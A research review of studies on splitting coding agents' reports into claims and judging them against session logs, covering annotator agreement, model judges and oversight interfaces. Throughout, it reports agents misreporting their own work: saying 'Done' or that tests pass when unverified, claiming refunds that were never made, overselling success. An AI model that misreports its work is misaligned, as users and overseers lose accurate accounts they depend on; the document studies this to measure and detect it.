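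How much people correct depends on effort as well as belief. In an experiment described in *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people reviewed tables of emissions data that a model had already annotated. When they had to supply a correction for every error they flagged, they made fewer corrections and left more errors in place, though they also changed fewer correct entries. Claim-editing interfaces also make accepting easier than correcting, because people can accept a claim with one click but have to type to rewrite it.

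However, people don't accept everything a machine suggests. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), students who saw a model's suggested labels for tweets corrected many of them, even though they weren't experts. Choosing another label from a list is quicker than rewriting a claim, so this may be better evidence about labeling than about splitting reports into claims.

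### The case for drafts

The most obvious advantage is lower cost. Even with drafts, Min and colleagues paid about $4 per biography, because each one contained 26 to 41 facts. Neither they nor Lewis and colleagues measured how much time the drafts saved. However, an early experiment with part-of-speech tags, which Berzak and colleagues cite, found that correcting a program's output was much faster than annotating from scratch and produced more consistent, higher-quality annotations. The 2016 experiment contradicts the finding about quality, but not those about speed and consistency. Anchoring would produce the gain in consistency even if the annotations were no better.

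Drafts can also help people notice things they would have overlooked. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators marked what texts revealed about their speakers, in batches of more than 10,000 items. An expert later reviewed a subset chosen because it contained disagreements. On that subset, the labels the annotators had given were usually right (precision was above 0.9 for eight of nine labels), but for most labels they had missed many cases (recall was often around 0.5). Recall on the full data was presumably higher, since the subset was chosen for its disagreements. Still, the annotators seem to have missed labels much more often than they added false ones, and someone listing claims from a long agent report could easily miss some too.

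A draft doesn't help annotators find claims it leaves out, though. Lewis and colleagues separately ran their system, without human correction, on 250 responses in which a chatbot declined to answer. It missed 19 of the refusals, and in 7 of those the model had left the refusal out of its list of claims. One response began by declining to provide other people's passwords. The model extracted nine claims from it about privacy and account recovery but left out the refusal. An equivalent error in an agent report would be leaving out "I couldn't run the tests", which may be the sentence the user most needs to see. An annotator correcting that draft would have to notice the omission without a wrong claim to prompt them.

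The third advantage is uniform granularity, which matters most when comparing agents. If one annotator splits every report twice as finely as another, an agent's score could depend on who annotated its reports. Giving annotators a common draft removes much of that variation, but it imposes the model's convention for splitting claims. The automatic methods that Wanner and colleagues compared differed by a factor of two in the number of supported claims they found, so two teams using different methods could each report high agreement on corrected drafts and still have very different claim sets.

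The *WhoSaidIt* annotators saw the model's answer only after making their own first judgment. People splitting a report into claims could likewise write their own list first, then use the machine's draft to look for omissions. Comparing the first lists would measure how well people agree on their own, and the final lists would be more complete. This would save less time than correcting the machine's draft directly, so it might make sense only for a sample of reports.

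A check that takes less work would be to give two annotators drafts from different models, as Berzak and colleagues did with parsers. If they agreed much less than two people who had corrected the same draft, the difference would be a reasonable estimate of how much sharing a draft had raised agreement.

### Are corrected drafts more alike than independent claim sets?

The published scores don't clearly show that people agree more when they correct a machine's draft than when they split text independently, though one would expect them to. Annotators who independently split statements from health videos had an agreement of 0.92, higher than the mean F1 of 0.86 for the students who corrected drafts. When Song and colleagues gave annotators a common draft for single sentences, strict F1 was between 0.74 and 0.86. The only score from independent splitting that is far below these is the similarity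 of 48 out of 100 for Czech and Slovak news comments.

Length explains some of this. The health statements averaged 1.8 claims and the chatbot turns 3.9, so the turns gave people more to disagree about. The news comments, with about three claims each, are closer in length to the turns, so the gap between 48 and 86 looks like a large effect of drafting. But the people reading the comments also had to select the claims worth checking, while DeepSeek's drafts were meant to list everything, which left the students much less selecting to do. A quarter of the students' final claims were out of scope, and many of these would not have been on a list limited to checkable facts.

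The studies also differed in their matching rules, languages, training and kinds of text, so subtracting one of these numbers from another would not isolate the effect of the draft.

For an agent report of about four claims, 0.86 is best treated as an optimistic estimate of how closely two people following similar guidelines would agree without a draft. It is more directly relevant to a team that plans to give all its annotators the same draft and needs to know how much the final claim sets will depend on who corrects them. But the figure comes from chatbot conversations, so even that team would have to measure its own agreement on agent reports.

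## Studies that annotated real agent reports

No published study seems to have had two people independently split the same agent reports into claims and compared the results. Researchers have annotated hundreds of real agent reports by hand and thousands with language models. But whenever they measured agreement, a user, a researcher or a model had already picked out the claims, so the figures measure agreement only on labels and verdicts.

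### The SWE-chat corpus

Most of this work uses *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of coding sessions from public GitHub repositories. The repositories' developers had installed Entire, a tool that records what a coding agent does and saves the record next to the code. Each session contains the developer's prompts, the agent's replies, and its tool calls with their results. Researchers therefore have both the agent's reports and the log, but they can't restore the environment as it was at the time.

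According to an earlier version of *SWE-chat*, the dataset's first release, in April 2026, had 6,000 sessions and 355,000 tool calls. By September the dataset had grown to almost 18,000 sessions and 2 million tool calls, and from 205 repositories to 707. The studies of agent reports seem to have used the first release, where 85% of the sessions came from Claude Code, so their results may partly reflect how that agent writes.

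The corpus also includes only sessions whose records the developer committed. When a developer abandons an agent's work entirely, nothing is saved, so reports on badly failed tasks are probably rarer in the corpus than in practice. The developers were early users of a new tool who agreed to make their sessions public.

Three studies have used these sessions to examine what agents tell their users. Earlier sections discussed two of them, and the third is *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Yang and colleagues annotated two separate sets of claims, so their study has two rows in the table.

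| Study | Who picked out the claims | Who judged them | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | A language model, which recorded episodes where developers objected | Two researchers, for 100 episodes | 78% on labels for the same episodes |
| Yang and colleagues, disputed claims | Users, by challenging a claim that the agent then conceded | Two authors independently | Mean kappa of 0.757 on the type of error |
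| Yang and colleagues, random sample | Apparently one author | The same author, with another verifying | None |
| Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich | A language model | A language model; a person rechecked 99 claims | Kappa of 0.185 between the model's verdicts and the person's |

### From complaints to disputed claims

Tang and colleagues studied what goes wrong between developers and coding agents. They had GPT-5.4 read 20,574 sessions, about 28% of them from SWE-chat, and record each episode in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. The same model then reviewed its records and discarded the 46% that the conversation didn't support. In 22.6% of the 16,118 remaining episodes, the agent had misreported its own work.

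Two researchers independently labeled 100 of these records. They agreed 78% of the time on average across six questions, ranging from 65% on the cause of the problem to 92% on whether somebody had resolved it. They agreed 79% of the time on the type of problem, the question that covers misreporting. None of these percentages measures how people split a report, because the researchers received each episode as a finished record, even if it spanned several messages.

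Tang and colleagues report raw agreement because kappa can be low when one label is very common, but raw agreement is just as hard to interpret then. The model labeled 91% of the episodes as having no visible resolution. If the researchers used the labels in the same proportions, they would have agreed on 83% of the records by chance, and their 92% agreement would correspond to a kappa of about 0.53.

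The researchers' 71% agreement on severity of damage is stranger. The model put 90.5% of all episodes in one category, effort or lost trust without damage to the system. Two people who each put that share of the records in the same category would agree on at least 81% of them. Unless the sample was unusual, at least one researcher used the categories quite differently from the model. The label counts, which were not published, would have settled this and let readers calculate kappa.

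Yang and colleagues started from 1,221 of these annotations about misreporting. They kept the cases in which a user challenged a claim about the agent's work and the agent then admitted the claim was wrong or unsupported. Removing cases with missing material left 395 claims from 297 cases.

The users had therefore mostly selected the claims already. If a user writes "wait, how did we suddenly go from 6 pending to 14?", an annotator doesn't have to search the report for claims, because the dispute is about one number. Annotators still had to decide what the agent had asserted, but they had much less freedom than someone who starts with a whole report.

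Two authors independently compared the claims with the logs and sorted the errors into 11 subtypes. These fall into four groups: misreported observations, evidence credited to the wrong thing, overstated success, and faulty technical explanations. Overstated success accounted for 69% of the claims. Since a claim could have more than one subtype, Yang and colleagues calculated a separate kappa for each subtype. The kappas averaged 0.757 and ranged from 0.655 to 0.934.

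This is fairly good agreement on what kind of mistake a claim contains. But the mean kappa weights every subtype equally, though the largest has 110 claims and the smallest has three. With only three claims, kappa drops from 1 to about 0.80 if one coder misses a single claim. The paper doesn't list which kappa belongs to which subtype, so the lowest kappas could reflect a few decisions about a rare error or real disagreement about a common one.

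The labels also depend on how annotators word the claim. The agent that wrote "Done" and the one that said its fix was "already on that PR" had both pushed real work, but it wasn't in the pull request when they reported it. Yang and colleagues classify "Done" as overstated completeness, because the task wasn't finished, and the other report as crediting work to the wrong version. If an annotator had rewritten "Done" as "the changes are on the pull request", the wrong-version label might have fit just as well. Coders who had to write the claims themselves first could therefore disagree more about the type of error than these two did.

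The authors couldn't assign a subtype to 56 of the 395 claims (14%) because the records didn't show the state of the work. That share is high, given that in every one of these cases the user had complained and the agent had conceded the point. The paper doesn't make clear whether the kappas include these 56 claims. If they don't, they leave out what were probably the hardest claims.

### A random sample of reports

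Yang and colleagues also drew 500 sessions at random, taking at most one report from each, because disputed claims can't be used to estimate how common false claims are. Thirty-three sessions had no suitable report, 16 reports were out of scope, and 16 were too unclear to classify. Of the remaining 435 reports, 62 contained one unfaithful claim, 43 contained two, and 57 contained three or more. In total, 162 reports contained at least one unfaithful claim, which is the 37.24% mentioned at the start.

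Under the paper's annotation rules, a claim is faithful only if the records support its scope, its conditions and the state it describes. It is unfaithful only if it conflicts with the evidence or clearly goes beyond it, and the lack of a test isn't enough to make it unfaithful. The paper has no comparable rule for splitting a report into claims.

One of its cases shows why such a rule would matter. An agent reported "7 locations updated", but at one of the seven, a chart button, it had only added supporting code. One annotator could list this as a single false claim, and another as six true claims and one false one. Both would count the report as unfaithful, so the 37% wouldn't change, but the share of false claims would.

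In the other case, an agent said it had built an entity list with "infinite scroll", but the list loaded more entries when the user pressed a button. Someone who recorded the claim as "an entity list was added" would have found no error. If the report had no other errors, leaving out "infinite scroll" would have changed its rating from unfaithful to faithful.

### Verification is different from independent annotation

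In the random sample, one author annotated the reports and another verified the annotations. Verification can catch mistakes and takes much less work than annotating the reports twice. But the verifier sees the first person's claims and verdicts, so there is no independent second set of claims to use in calculating agreement.

Yang and colleagues don't report an acceptance rate or an agreement figure for this sample, which is better than giving a figure that readers would misinterpret. If the verifier had accepted 98% of the annotations, that wouldn't mean that two people agree 98% of the time. Verifying a claim set is much like correcting a machine draft, and the parser experiment by Berzak and colleagues showed that people correcting a draft leave in place many choices they wouldn't have made themselves.

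Baumann and colleagues used both procedures in SWE-chat, each for different labels. For users' prompts and whole sessions, two annotators first agreed on labels for 10 examples, then labeled 90 more independently before discussing their differences. Kappa was 0.71 for the purpose of a prompt and 0.83 for whether and how the user was pushing back. For types of repository, the second annotator only reviewed the first one's labels, and the paper gives no kappa for these.

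Other papers on agents report agreement after review or discussion, which can make annotations look more reproducible than they are. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), two annotators judged about 8,800 units from 20 runs of AI research agents, including about 286 claims per run. Their independent judgments had a kappa of 0.83, and agreement was 1.0 after they discussed every disagreement. Only the 0.83 helps predict how closely another pair of annotators would agree, and it measures agreement on verdicts about individual units, mostly from texts about the outside world.

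*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) reports 92% to 94% agreement for three sets of annotations on agent sessions. This is "final agreement" after a double review, in which people checked or rewrote existing annotations, so it is more comparable to the 1.0 figure than to the 0.83 figure.

In *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), language-model agents made two passes over a set of research papers to extract claims, and a person merged the results into a table of 17 claims. The paper doesn't report a reliability coefficient because the two passes weren't independent and a coefficient would imply that they were.

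### A dispute about evidence

Two people can also disagree about a verdict because they have different standards of evidence. Yang and colleagues describe an agent's report that running `npm install` had generated the file package-lock.json. (npm installs JavaScript packages, and this file records their exact versions.) The log showed that the file hadn't existed before and that the installation had succeeded in the same folder, but the agent never checked whether the file was there afterwards.

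The claim passed human annotation because creating this file is a normal effect of the command. FaithDetector, a system that Yang and colleagues built to find unfaithful claims, flagged the claim because nothing in the log confirmed that the file existed.

Both standards are reasonable. People routinely rely on the usual behavior of tools, and a log in which the agent confirmed every side effect would be too long to be practical, so an annotator who requires an observation will reject many true claims. But an annotator who trusts the tool will approve some false ones, because usual behavior has exceptions. For example, npm has a setting that stops it from writing this file.

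To resolve this disagreement, the guidelines would have to state which side effects annotators may assume. Splitting the claims more finely wouldn't resolve it. If an annotator listed "npm install ran" and "package-lock.json was generated" separately, everyone would accept the first but still disagree about the second.

The choice also affects a detector's measured performance. Yang and colleagues scored FaithDetector on 2,356 claims from 409 reports, using the human annotations as ground truth. Its published precision and recall imply that 484 of these claims were unfaithful, and that the detector found 421 of them and raised 42 false alarms. The alarm about package-lock.json would count as false by this standard. If many of the 42 are similar, the detector's 91% precision partly reflects whether it makes the same assumptions as the annotators.

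### Claims that a model extracted

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich covered far more reports by using a model to split them into claims. They treated the agent's last message in each session as its report, which gave them 5,450 reports, and used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, to extract 20,641 claims. They matched 45% of the claims to the log using fixed rules that looked for file names and commands, and used a language model for most of the others.

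To test the model's verdicts, a person reviewed 99 of the claims it had decided and judged whether an action in the log supported each one. The person didn't see the model's answers.

| | Model: supported | Model: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Person: supported | 29 | 7 |
| Person: unsupported | 37 | 26 |

The annotators agreed on 56% of the claims, for a kappa of 0.185. The paper gives a 95% interval of 0.109 to 0.262, which looks too narrow. The standard formula gives roughly 0.03 to 0.34 for these counts, so agreement could have been anywhere from near chance to modest.

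The model marked 67% of the claims as supported, compared with 36% for the person. The person agreed with 79% of the model's "unsupported" verdicts but only 44% of its "supported" ones. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich sensibly draw no conclusions from the model's verdicts.

They interpret the result as leniency by the model. They may well be right, but they don't report verdicts from a second person, so some of the 37 claims in the largest cell could reflect a strict coder instead. The question is also hard to answer for outcome claims such as "the login bug is gone", because one reader may accept the edit as support while another wants to see a login attempt.

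In an earlier round, the same 99 claims could also be judged "partial", and 77% of the judgments were. Kappa was 0.106, which Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich attribute to the large share of "partial" judgments. They later replaced this scheme with the yes-or-no question.

The 77% may reflect how finely the reports were split into claims. "Partial" is the natural verdict when a claim makes two assertions and only one has support, such as B's "the login bug was fixed in auth.py" when the log shows the edit but no test of the login. If many of the claims were like this, splitting them further would have replaced each vague verdict with two clear ones. Such claims could also explain the table above, if the person rounded partial support down to "unsupported" and the model rounded it up. But a claim with a single assertion can also have partial support, and the paper doesn't break down the 77%, so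 this is only a guess.

### What the extraction check covered

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also checked how well the model extracted steps from the plans that agents state before they act, rather than from their reports. A person compared 50 passages with the 171 planned steps the model had extracted from them. Thirty-three of the steps weren't in the text, so precision was 0.807. The model missed no steps in 41 of the 50 passages, a rate of 0.820, and the paper combines the two figures into an F1 of 0.814.

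That F1 combines precision measured over steps with recall measured over passages, so it isn't a standard F1. If the model missed one step in each of the other nine passages, it found 138 of 147 steps, which gives a recall of 0.94 and an F1 of 0.87. Recall by steps would fall below 0.82 only if the model missed more than 30 steps in those nine passages, so mixing the units probably made the result look worse than it was.

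The sample may have had the opposite effect. In the whole corpus, the model extracted no planned steps from 73% of the passages and an average of 3.4 from the rest. The 50 passages in the check also averaged 3.4, so the check seems to have included only passages where the model found at least one step. If so, it couldn't catch cases where the model missed every step of a clear plan.

The 0.814 does not transfer directly to agent reports. Some of the invented steps were intentions that the model had inferred from the description of a fix. The corresponding error in a report would be to list "the test suite was run" when the agent wrote only that the tests pass, and the check on plans did not measure how often the model did that.

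How the model split the reports also affects the paper's main result, that a report refers to only about one in eleven of the agent's actions. Each claim can match at most one action, although Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich write that the measure doesn't depend on the number of claims. In a session with the median four claims and 59 tool calls, the report can't be credited with more than 7% of the actions, however informative it is. If an agent writes "I updated all 12 config files" and the model extracts one claim, the report gets credit for one edit instead of 12. Reports surely omit most actions, but the exact share depends heavily on how finely the model splits them.

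### Different counts from the same corpus

The two studies found different numbers of claims per report. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found 20,641 claims in 5,450 reports, or 3.8 per report. The evaluation by Yang and colleagues includes 2,356 claims from 409 reports, or 5.8 per report, even though it leaves out claims the annotators couldn't resolve.

This might mean that the people split reports more finely than the model did, but there are other explanations:

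- The reports differ. The last message of a session can be a one-line reply, while Yang and colleagues looked for complete reports and excluded those outside their scope. The 409 also had at least one claim with a clear verdict, whereas the 5,450 may include reports with no claims at all.
- The definitions of a claim differ. The model's instructions asked for what the agent did, didn't do or achieved. Yang and colleagues also counted diagnoses and technical explanations if they concerned the task, which adds claims without splitting anything more finely.

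Matching the two claim sets for reports that appear in both studies would distinguish between these explanations. Although this would compare people's claims with a model's rather than two people's with each other, it would use real agent reports.

The shares of false or unsupported claims also differ. In the evaluation by Yang and colleagues, 484 of the 2,356 claims (21%) were unfaithful. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich report that 35% of the claims they checked were unsupported, and consider this a lower bound because the model that judged claims was lenient. If the 99 claims that a person rechecked are typical, that person would have rejected at least 56% of the claims the model decided. That is about 30% of all claims, even if every match by the fixed rules was correct.

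Much of this gap probably comes from different standards of evidence. The person who rechecked the claims looked for an action that supported each one, whereas Yang and colleagues didn't call a claim unfaithful just because nobody had tested it. Differences in splitting may have contributed, but these data can't show how much.

Judging whole sessions produces a much lower figure. In *measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, the research organization Transluce used language models to search 8,600 transcripts, from SWE-chat and its own internal work, for agents that oversold their success. Baumann and colleagues report that it found overselling in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions, whereas Yang and colleagues found an unfaithful claim in 37% of reports. A judge who reads a whole session for overselling can ignore a wrong count or a doubtful explanation, but someone who checks every claim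 has to record it. The two figures therefore measure different things, though a reader who saw only one would get a very different idea of how honest coding agents are.

### Other studies that fix the claims in advance

Some researchers don't split reports into claims. *MCAIR* (2026) checks only whether a report claims that the task is complete, and compares this with whether the agent could have completed it. The tasks run in controlled environments, where the researchers can make a necessary tool unavailable and so know in advance that the agent must fail. This method makes annotation much easier, but it can't detect when a report is right about completing the task but wrong about how many tests passed.

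Other studies select claims with a program. In *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, Lei and Lei (2026) studied announcements from an agent that coordinates other agents on a live platform. They searched 179 announcements for "PASS", check marks and similar signs, extracted the identifiers of the reported fixes, and narrowed these by hand to 10 claims about specific code changes. Anyone who runs the same search will get the same candidates, but the search will miss fixes that the agent reported in ordinary words.

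Lei and Lei checked the 10 claims with fixed rules and found the reported code in the stated file for six. They argue that such rules remove subjective judgment. However, they couldn't reproduce one of the four failures, because the code was within the area they had searched and they hadn't recorded the exact rule that made the claim fail. Another failure depended on which folders they chose to search. The choices of rule and folders affected the verdicts as much as an annotator's judgment would have.

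*Canonical Procedural Actions* (2026) presents a protocol for labeling the steps in logs of agents' tool use. The protocol could help people agree on what an agent did, but it doesn't cover what the agent reported. The paper leaves human validation to a follow-up study.

The most relevant comparison between two people is in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026), where annotators start with a list of facts about a coding task instead of splitting the agent's report into claims. They decide whether the report states, implies or omits each fact. Two annotators also judged whether the report contained enough information to support a given answer about the task, and they agreed on 32 of 45 cases (71%, kappa = 0.44).

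The main difficulty was that reports gave a general fact without the details. An automated check had rated 35 of the cases as only partly sufficient. One annotator raised the rating for 5 of these, and the other did so for 11.

A and B have the same problem when they decide whether "All 41 tests pass" also implies that the agent ran the tests. If two people agree only moderately on what a report conveys when given the exact question, they may well agree less when each has to think of the implied claims alone. But the 45 cases came from a difficult group, in which the report mentioned a fact and a reader still couldn't recover the answer. Agreement should be higher for a plain statement such as "I did not touch the config".

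## Evidence on expertise and access to the environment

An engineer who can open an agent's log may well split its report differently from someone who has only the message. However, most of the relevant studies gave people claims that someone else had already picked out, and measured how accurate their verdicts were or how often they agreed, not how they would split a report.

### Specialists checking research reports

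In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested how accurately specialists can check long research reports written by AI search agents. These reports cover the scientific literature, not the agent's own work. The specialists were PhD students who had published in fields such as control theory and public health. Each wrote six research questions in their specialty, AI systems wrote reports in response, and the specialist chose the three reports they felt most confident about checking.

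Huang and colleagues chose whole sentences partly to avoid errors from splitting, so their study measures only the accuracy of verdicts. About 40 sentences were judged per report, and a sentence counted as supported only if every part of it was supported.

The sentences included 143 hidden tests with known answers. In 120 of them, the researchers had inserted an error, such as a misattributed citation or an overgeneralization. Working alone, the specialists judged 87 of the 143 tests correctly (60.8%). Marking every test as unsupported would have scored 84%, though the specialists couldn't have known this because they didn't know how many tests contained errors. Their main problem was missing errors, since they caught only between 53% and 73% of the inserted ones, depending on how many of the other 23 tests they judged correctly.

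The specialists then audited their labels in three rounds. In each round, a model labeled the same sentences. When its label differed from the current one, the specialist compared the reasons for both and chose between them. Accuracy rose to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%, with a stronger model or checking system each time.

The published percentages for the first round imply these counts:

| Before the audit | Test sentences | Specialist correct after the audit |
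|---|---|---|
| Specialist and model both correct | 64 | 64 |
| Only the model correct | 40 | 32 |
| Only the specialist correct | 23 | 19 |
| Both wrong | 16 | 0 |

This result is more encouraging than the parser experiment by Berzak and colleagues, because the specialists accepted most of the good corrections and rejected most of the bad ones. But auditing did not fix the 16 sentences that the specialists and the model both had wrong, because only disagreements prompted another look. No group in the study reviewed its own labels without a model, so some of the improvement may have come from looking twice.

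Each report had only one specialist, so these results don't measure agreement between specialists. About a month later, the specialists again judged the sentences that weren't tests and gave the same verdict 92.7% of the time. This wasn't an independent repetition, because they could see the models' verdicts and reasons.

The study also does not show how much expertise helps, because no non-specialists did the same task. The only comparison comes from a pilot, for which Huang and colleagues report impressions instead of numbers. A researcher who knew how to train language models by reinforcement learning was often slower and less reliable on a report about retrieving documents for them, and vice versa. Second annotators from a slightly different field often deferred to the first, which can raise agreement without making the verdicts more accurate. A web developer paired with a database specialist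 might also defer when checking an agent's report if they can see each other's work.

### How expertise might change a claim set

None of the splitting studies described earlier gave the same texts to experts and non-experts, so claims about how expertise affects splitting are based mostly on reasoning.

Expertise could raise agreement because experts share an understanding of what technical phrases imply. If an agent reports that it "committed and pushed the fix", two developers will probably each write two claims, because committing a change only records it in the local repository. People who don't know this might write one claim or two.

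Experts also know more ways a statement can be wrong, which could lower agreement. For example, an older fact-checking dataset labels "Lawson was first established in 1975" as true. Huang and colleagues relabeled it false because, although the Japanese company was established in 1975, the brand began with an American dairy store in 1939. An annotator who knew this history might write a claim about only the Japanese company, while another would copy the sentence unchanged.

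The same thing can happen with "All 41 tests pass". One developer may add the claim that the agent skipped no tests, and another may add that the 3 new tests are among the 41. Suppose A and B, whose strict F1 on the login report was 0.55, each add two implied claims. F1 rises to 0.67 if they add the same two and falls to 0.40 if they add different ones. Telling annotators to list what a report implies could therefore make experts less consistent unless the guidelines also specify which implications to include.

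Subject knowledge isn't enough to decide which sentences contain checkable claims either. In the ExpertQA dataset, experts rated sentences from chatbots' answers for factual correctness. DeepFact's automatic checker gave different verdicts from the experts on 90 of 200 such sentences, and Huang and colleagues found that 14 of those 90 contained nothing to verify. One only suggested that the user narrow down the question. The experts may have had to rate every sentence, so these ratings aren't necessarily mistakes.

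### Three levels of access

An annotator may have only the report, the report and the log, or the report and an environment that is still running or that someone has restored. For the login report, the options are roughly these:

| Claim | Report only | With the log | With the environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent ran the tests | No verdict possible | Look for the test run | The final state may not show it |
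| All 41 tests pass | No verdict possible | Read the result of the last run | Run the tests again |
| The login bug is fixed | No verdict possible | Only if the agent tried to log in | Try to log in |
| The config was not changed | No verdict possible | Only if the log would show every change | Compare it with an earlier copy |

Annotators don't need the log or the environment to list claims, but seeing either could change what they list. Suppose the log shows that the agent ran 41 of the project's 60 tests and that all 41 passed. Two annotators who have seen this log might still record different claims. One might write "the agent ran the whole suite", because the 19 tests it didn't run make that claim worth checking, and mark it false. The other might write "the 41 tests that the agent ran passed" and mark it true.

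The second annotator changed the claim to fit the evidence. This makes the claim easy to check, but it hides the problem from a user who took "all" to mean the whole suite. Leaving out claims that can't be checked against the log has a similar effect. If the agent never tried to log in, an annotator might replace "the login bug is fixed" with "auth.py was edited", and the report would look more reliable than it is.

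The closest study to this situation is *Generating Literal and Implied Subquestions to Fact-check Complex Claims* (2022), which produced the ClaimDecomp dataset. Annotators received political claims and a professional fact-checker's written justification for each verdict. They split each claim into yes-or-no questions that the justification answered, writing 6,555 questions about 1,200 claims. Some were literal questions that follow directly from the claim, but others were implied questions that are harder to predict from the claim alone, so the evidence affected what people wrote.

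ClaimDecomp measured agreement on splitting by comparing two annotators' sets of questions and marking each question whose meaning the other set didn't express. This is close to the whole-set rule, so differences in granularity mostly don't affect it. But both annotators had read the same justification, which gave them a common source of ideas, and they weren't supposed to write questions it didn't answer. They therefore probably agreed more than they would have with only the claim. No group worked without the justification, so we don't know how much more.

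A log also contains things the report doesn't mention. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* tests whether monitors can find consequential choices an agent never told the user about, such as assumptions it made when the instructions were incomplete. Annotators with the log will notice some of these omissions, which may be their most useful findings. But an omission isn't a claim in the report, and agreement will fall if one annotator includes omissions in the claim set and another doesn't. Recording omissions in a separate list would avoid this.

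The simplest safeguard against fitting claims to the evidence is to have annotators finish their claim sets before they open the log. They would probably still need the user's request to interpret a message such as "Done".

### Agreement on verdicts with shared evidence

Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, deliberately split claims without looking at the evidence, an approach they consider more realistic than ClaimDecomp's. They used a language model to split 399 rumors posted on Twitter during breaking news into 1,169 claims and checked the results by hand. Three PhD students in computer science then read news articles, labeled each claim as true, false or unverified, and highlighted the shortest set of sentences that justified the label.

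On a shared set of 300 claims, agreement on the verdicts was 0.81, measured with S, which sets chance agreement at one third when there are three labels. This means the verdicts matched about 87% of the time. In the full dataset, 58% of the claims were true, 34% unverified and 8% false. If the shared set had the same mix, a kappa-style correction for chance would give about 0.77, which is still good.

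The students agreed less on the evidence. The similarity of their highlighted passages, measured with BERTScore, was between 0.49 and 0.56, which Akhter and colleagues call moderate to strong overlap. Two students can highlight different passages without either being wrong, because news articles repeat each other and several sentences can justify the same verdict. Logs are repetitive too. But people who write claims while looking at the evidence could notice different passages and so write different claims, even if they would agree on the verdict for each claim.

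Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *VeriTrail*, found lower agreement on verdicts in a study that required much more reading. They used their own method to extract 560 claims from a language model's answers to 20 questions about the news. Four freelancers, chosen from six candidates after a screening test, judged every claim using the 9 or 10 articles associated with it. One of the researchers judged the same claims with access to all 1,479 articles.

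Krippendorff's alpha across the five annotators was 0.49. It was 0.68 for the 56% of claims where nobody reported being unsure, and 0.38 for the rest. So people can often tell which claims are hard, and asking them takes very little effort. But agreement was still well below perfect on the claims where nobody reported being unsure.

For 13% of the claims, the 9 or 10 articles weren't enough. Metropolitansky and Larson reasonably left the researcher's verdicts on these claims out of the agreement calculation, because the freelancers hadn't had the same evidence. Alpha therefore doesn't measure agreement between people with different access. The freelancers could also have agreed perfectly that a claim lacked support when the support was in an article they never saw. Two annotators who receive the same incomplete log could likewise agree and both be wrong.

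The instructions also asked the freelancers to split each claim mentally. For the example "As of 2021, India overtook China as the country with the largest population", they were to ask what must be true for the whole claim to be true. This gives three parts, including the implied one that China had the largest population before. The spreadsheet had no column for the parts, so if one freelancer considered the implied part and another overlooked it, the difference would appear only as a disagreement about the verdict. After reviewing the disagreements, Metropolitansky and Larson concluded that some came from mistakes and others from reasonable differences in interpreting the claim or the evidence.

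Another instruction limited the effect of expertise by requiring the freelancers to ignore everything they knew from elsewhere, even that Washington, D.C. is the capital of the United States. A similar rule for agent reports would have settled the dispute about the file that `npm install` normally creates, but would also have meant rejecting many true claims.

Better education may not explain why the annotators in the study by Akhter and colleagues agreed more. They weren't experts on the news events, and the two studies also differed in the claims, the amount of evidence and the measure of agreement.

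### People who have the log don't always find the error

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three user studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. Nobody in these studies split a report into claims. The first study recorded whether a person and the agent together completed a task, and the last two measured whether people could tell if the agent's answer was correct.

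In the first study, one participant asked the agent to order food. The log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser contained only two. So checking the live environment can reveal errors in the log as well as in the report. The agent's trace in these studies included written descriptions of its actions alongside screenshots. People who read such descriptions are still partly relying on the agent's own account, so researchers who give annotators "the log" should state whether it contains more than tool calls and their outputs.

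In another task, the agent had to compare the cost of annual aquarium passes and daily tickets. Three participants noticed that ticket prices changed from day to day, and they wanted different calculations, based on the average price, the highest price or only weekend prices. More access to the environment had revealed a choice that the agent's answer left open. Three people who noticed this might well have written three different claims about the savings.

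The third study tested a new interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions and linked them to the relevant parts of the trace. Participants judged whether eight answers were correct, four with the new interface and four with the old one. They could use the web freely, and many did the task themselves. They were right 72.9% of the time with the old interface and 77.1% with the new one, a difference of two judgments out of 48.

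Judging from the published confidence scores, participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the new one didn't help them catch more errors. The two extra correct judgments came from accepting answers that were right. Average confidence in the wrongly accepted answers rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale.

The list of requirements was similar to a claim set with verdicts already attached. The researchers had prepared it by hand, but if the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the list did too. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks contributed to people's confidence. Some participants wanted more detailed requirements, while others were satisfied with the level of detail.

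These participants had a soft limit of five minutes per answer, and trained annotators with more time might do better. Ordinary users, though, may check less thoroughly than the participants did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite interviews in which 17 developers said they oversaw agents with spot checks and rules of thumb, not full review.

Language models used as judges also have trouble with this evidence. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied simulated customer-service tasks in which an agent might tell a customer that it had processed a refund when the database contained no refund. The judges had to distinguish these false successes from real ones. The best of five judges reached an AUROC of only 0.65, even though some of the prompts included the full task specification. AUROC is the probability that a judge finds a randomly chosen false success more suspicious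 than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5.

The judges relied on confident wording, giving higher completion scores when the agent used words like "successfully", whether or not it had succeeded. In a second benchmark, the agents wrote no closing message, and the best judge scored 0.54 at telling false claims of success from admitted failures. In that benchmark, the judges were swayed by how much the agent had done.

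Because these judges are models, their mistakes don't show how human annotators would use a log. But a team that plans to have a model split reports and check the claims can't assume the model will base its verdicts on the log it is given.

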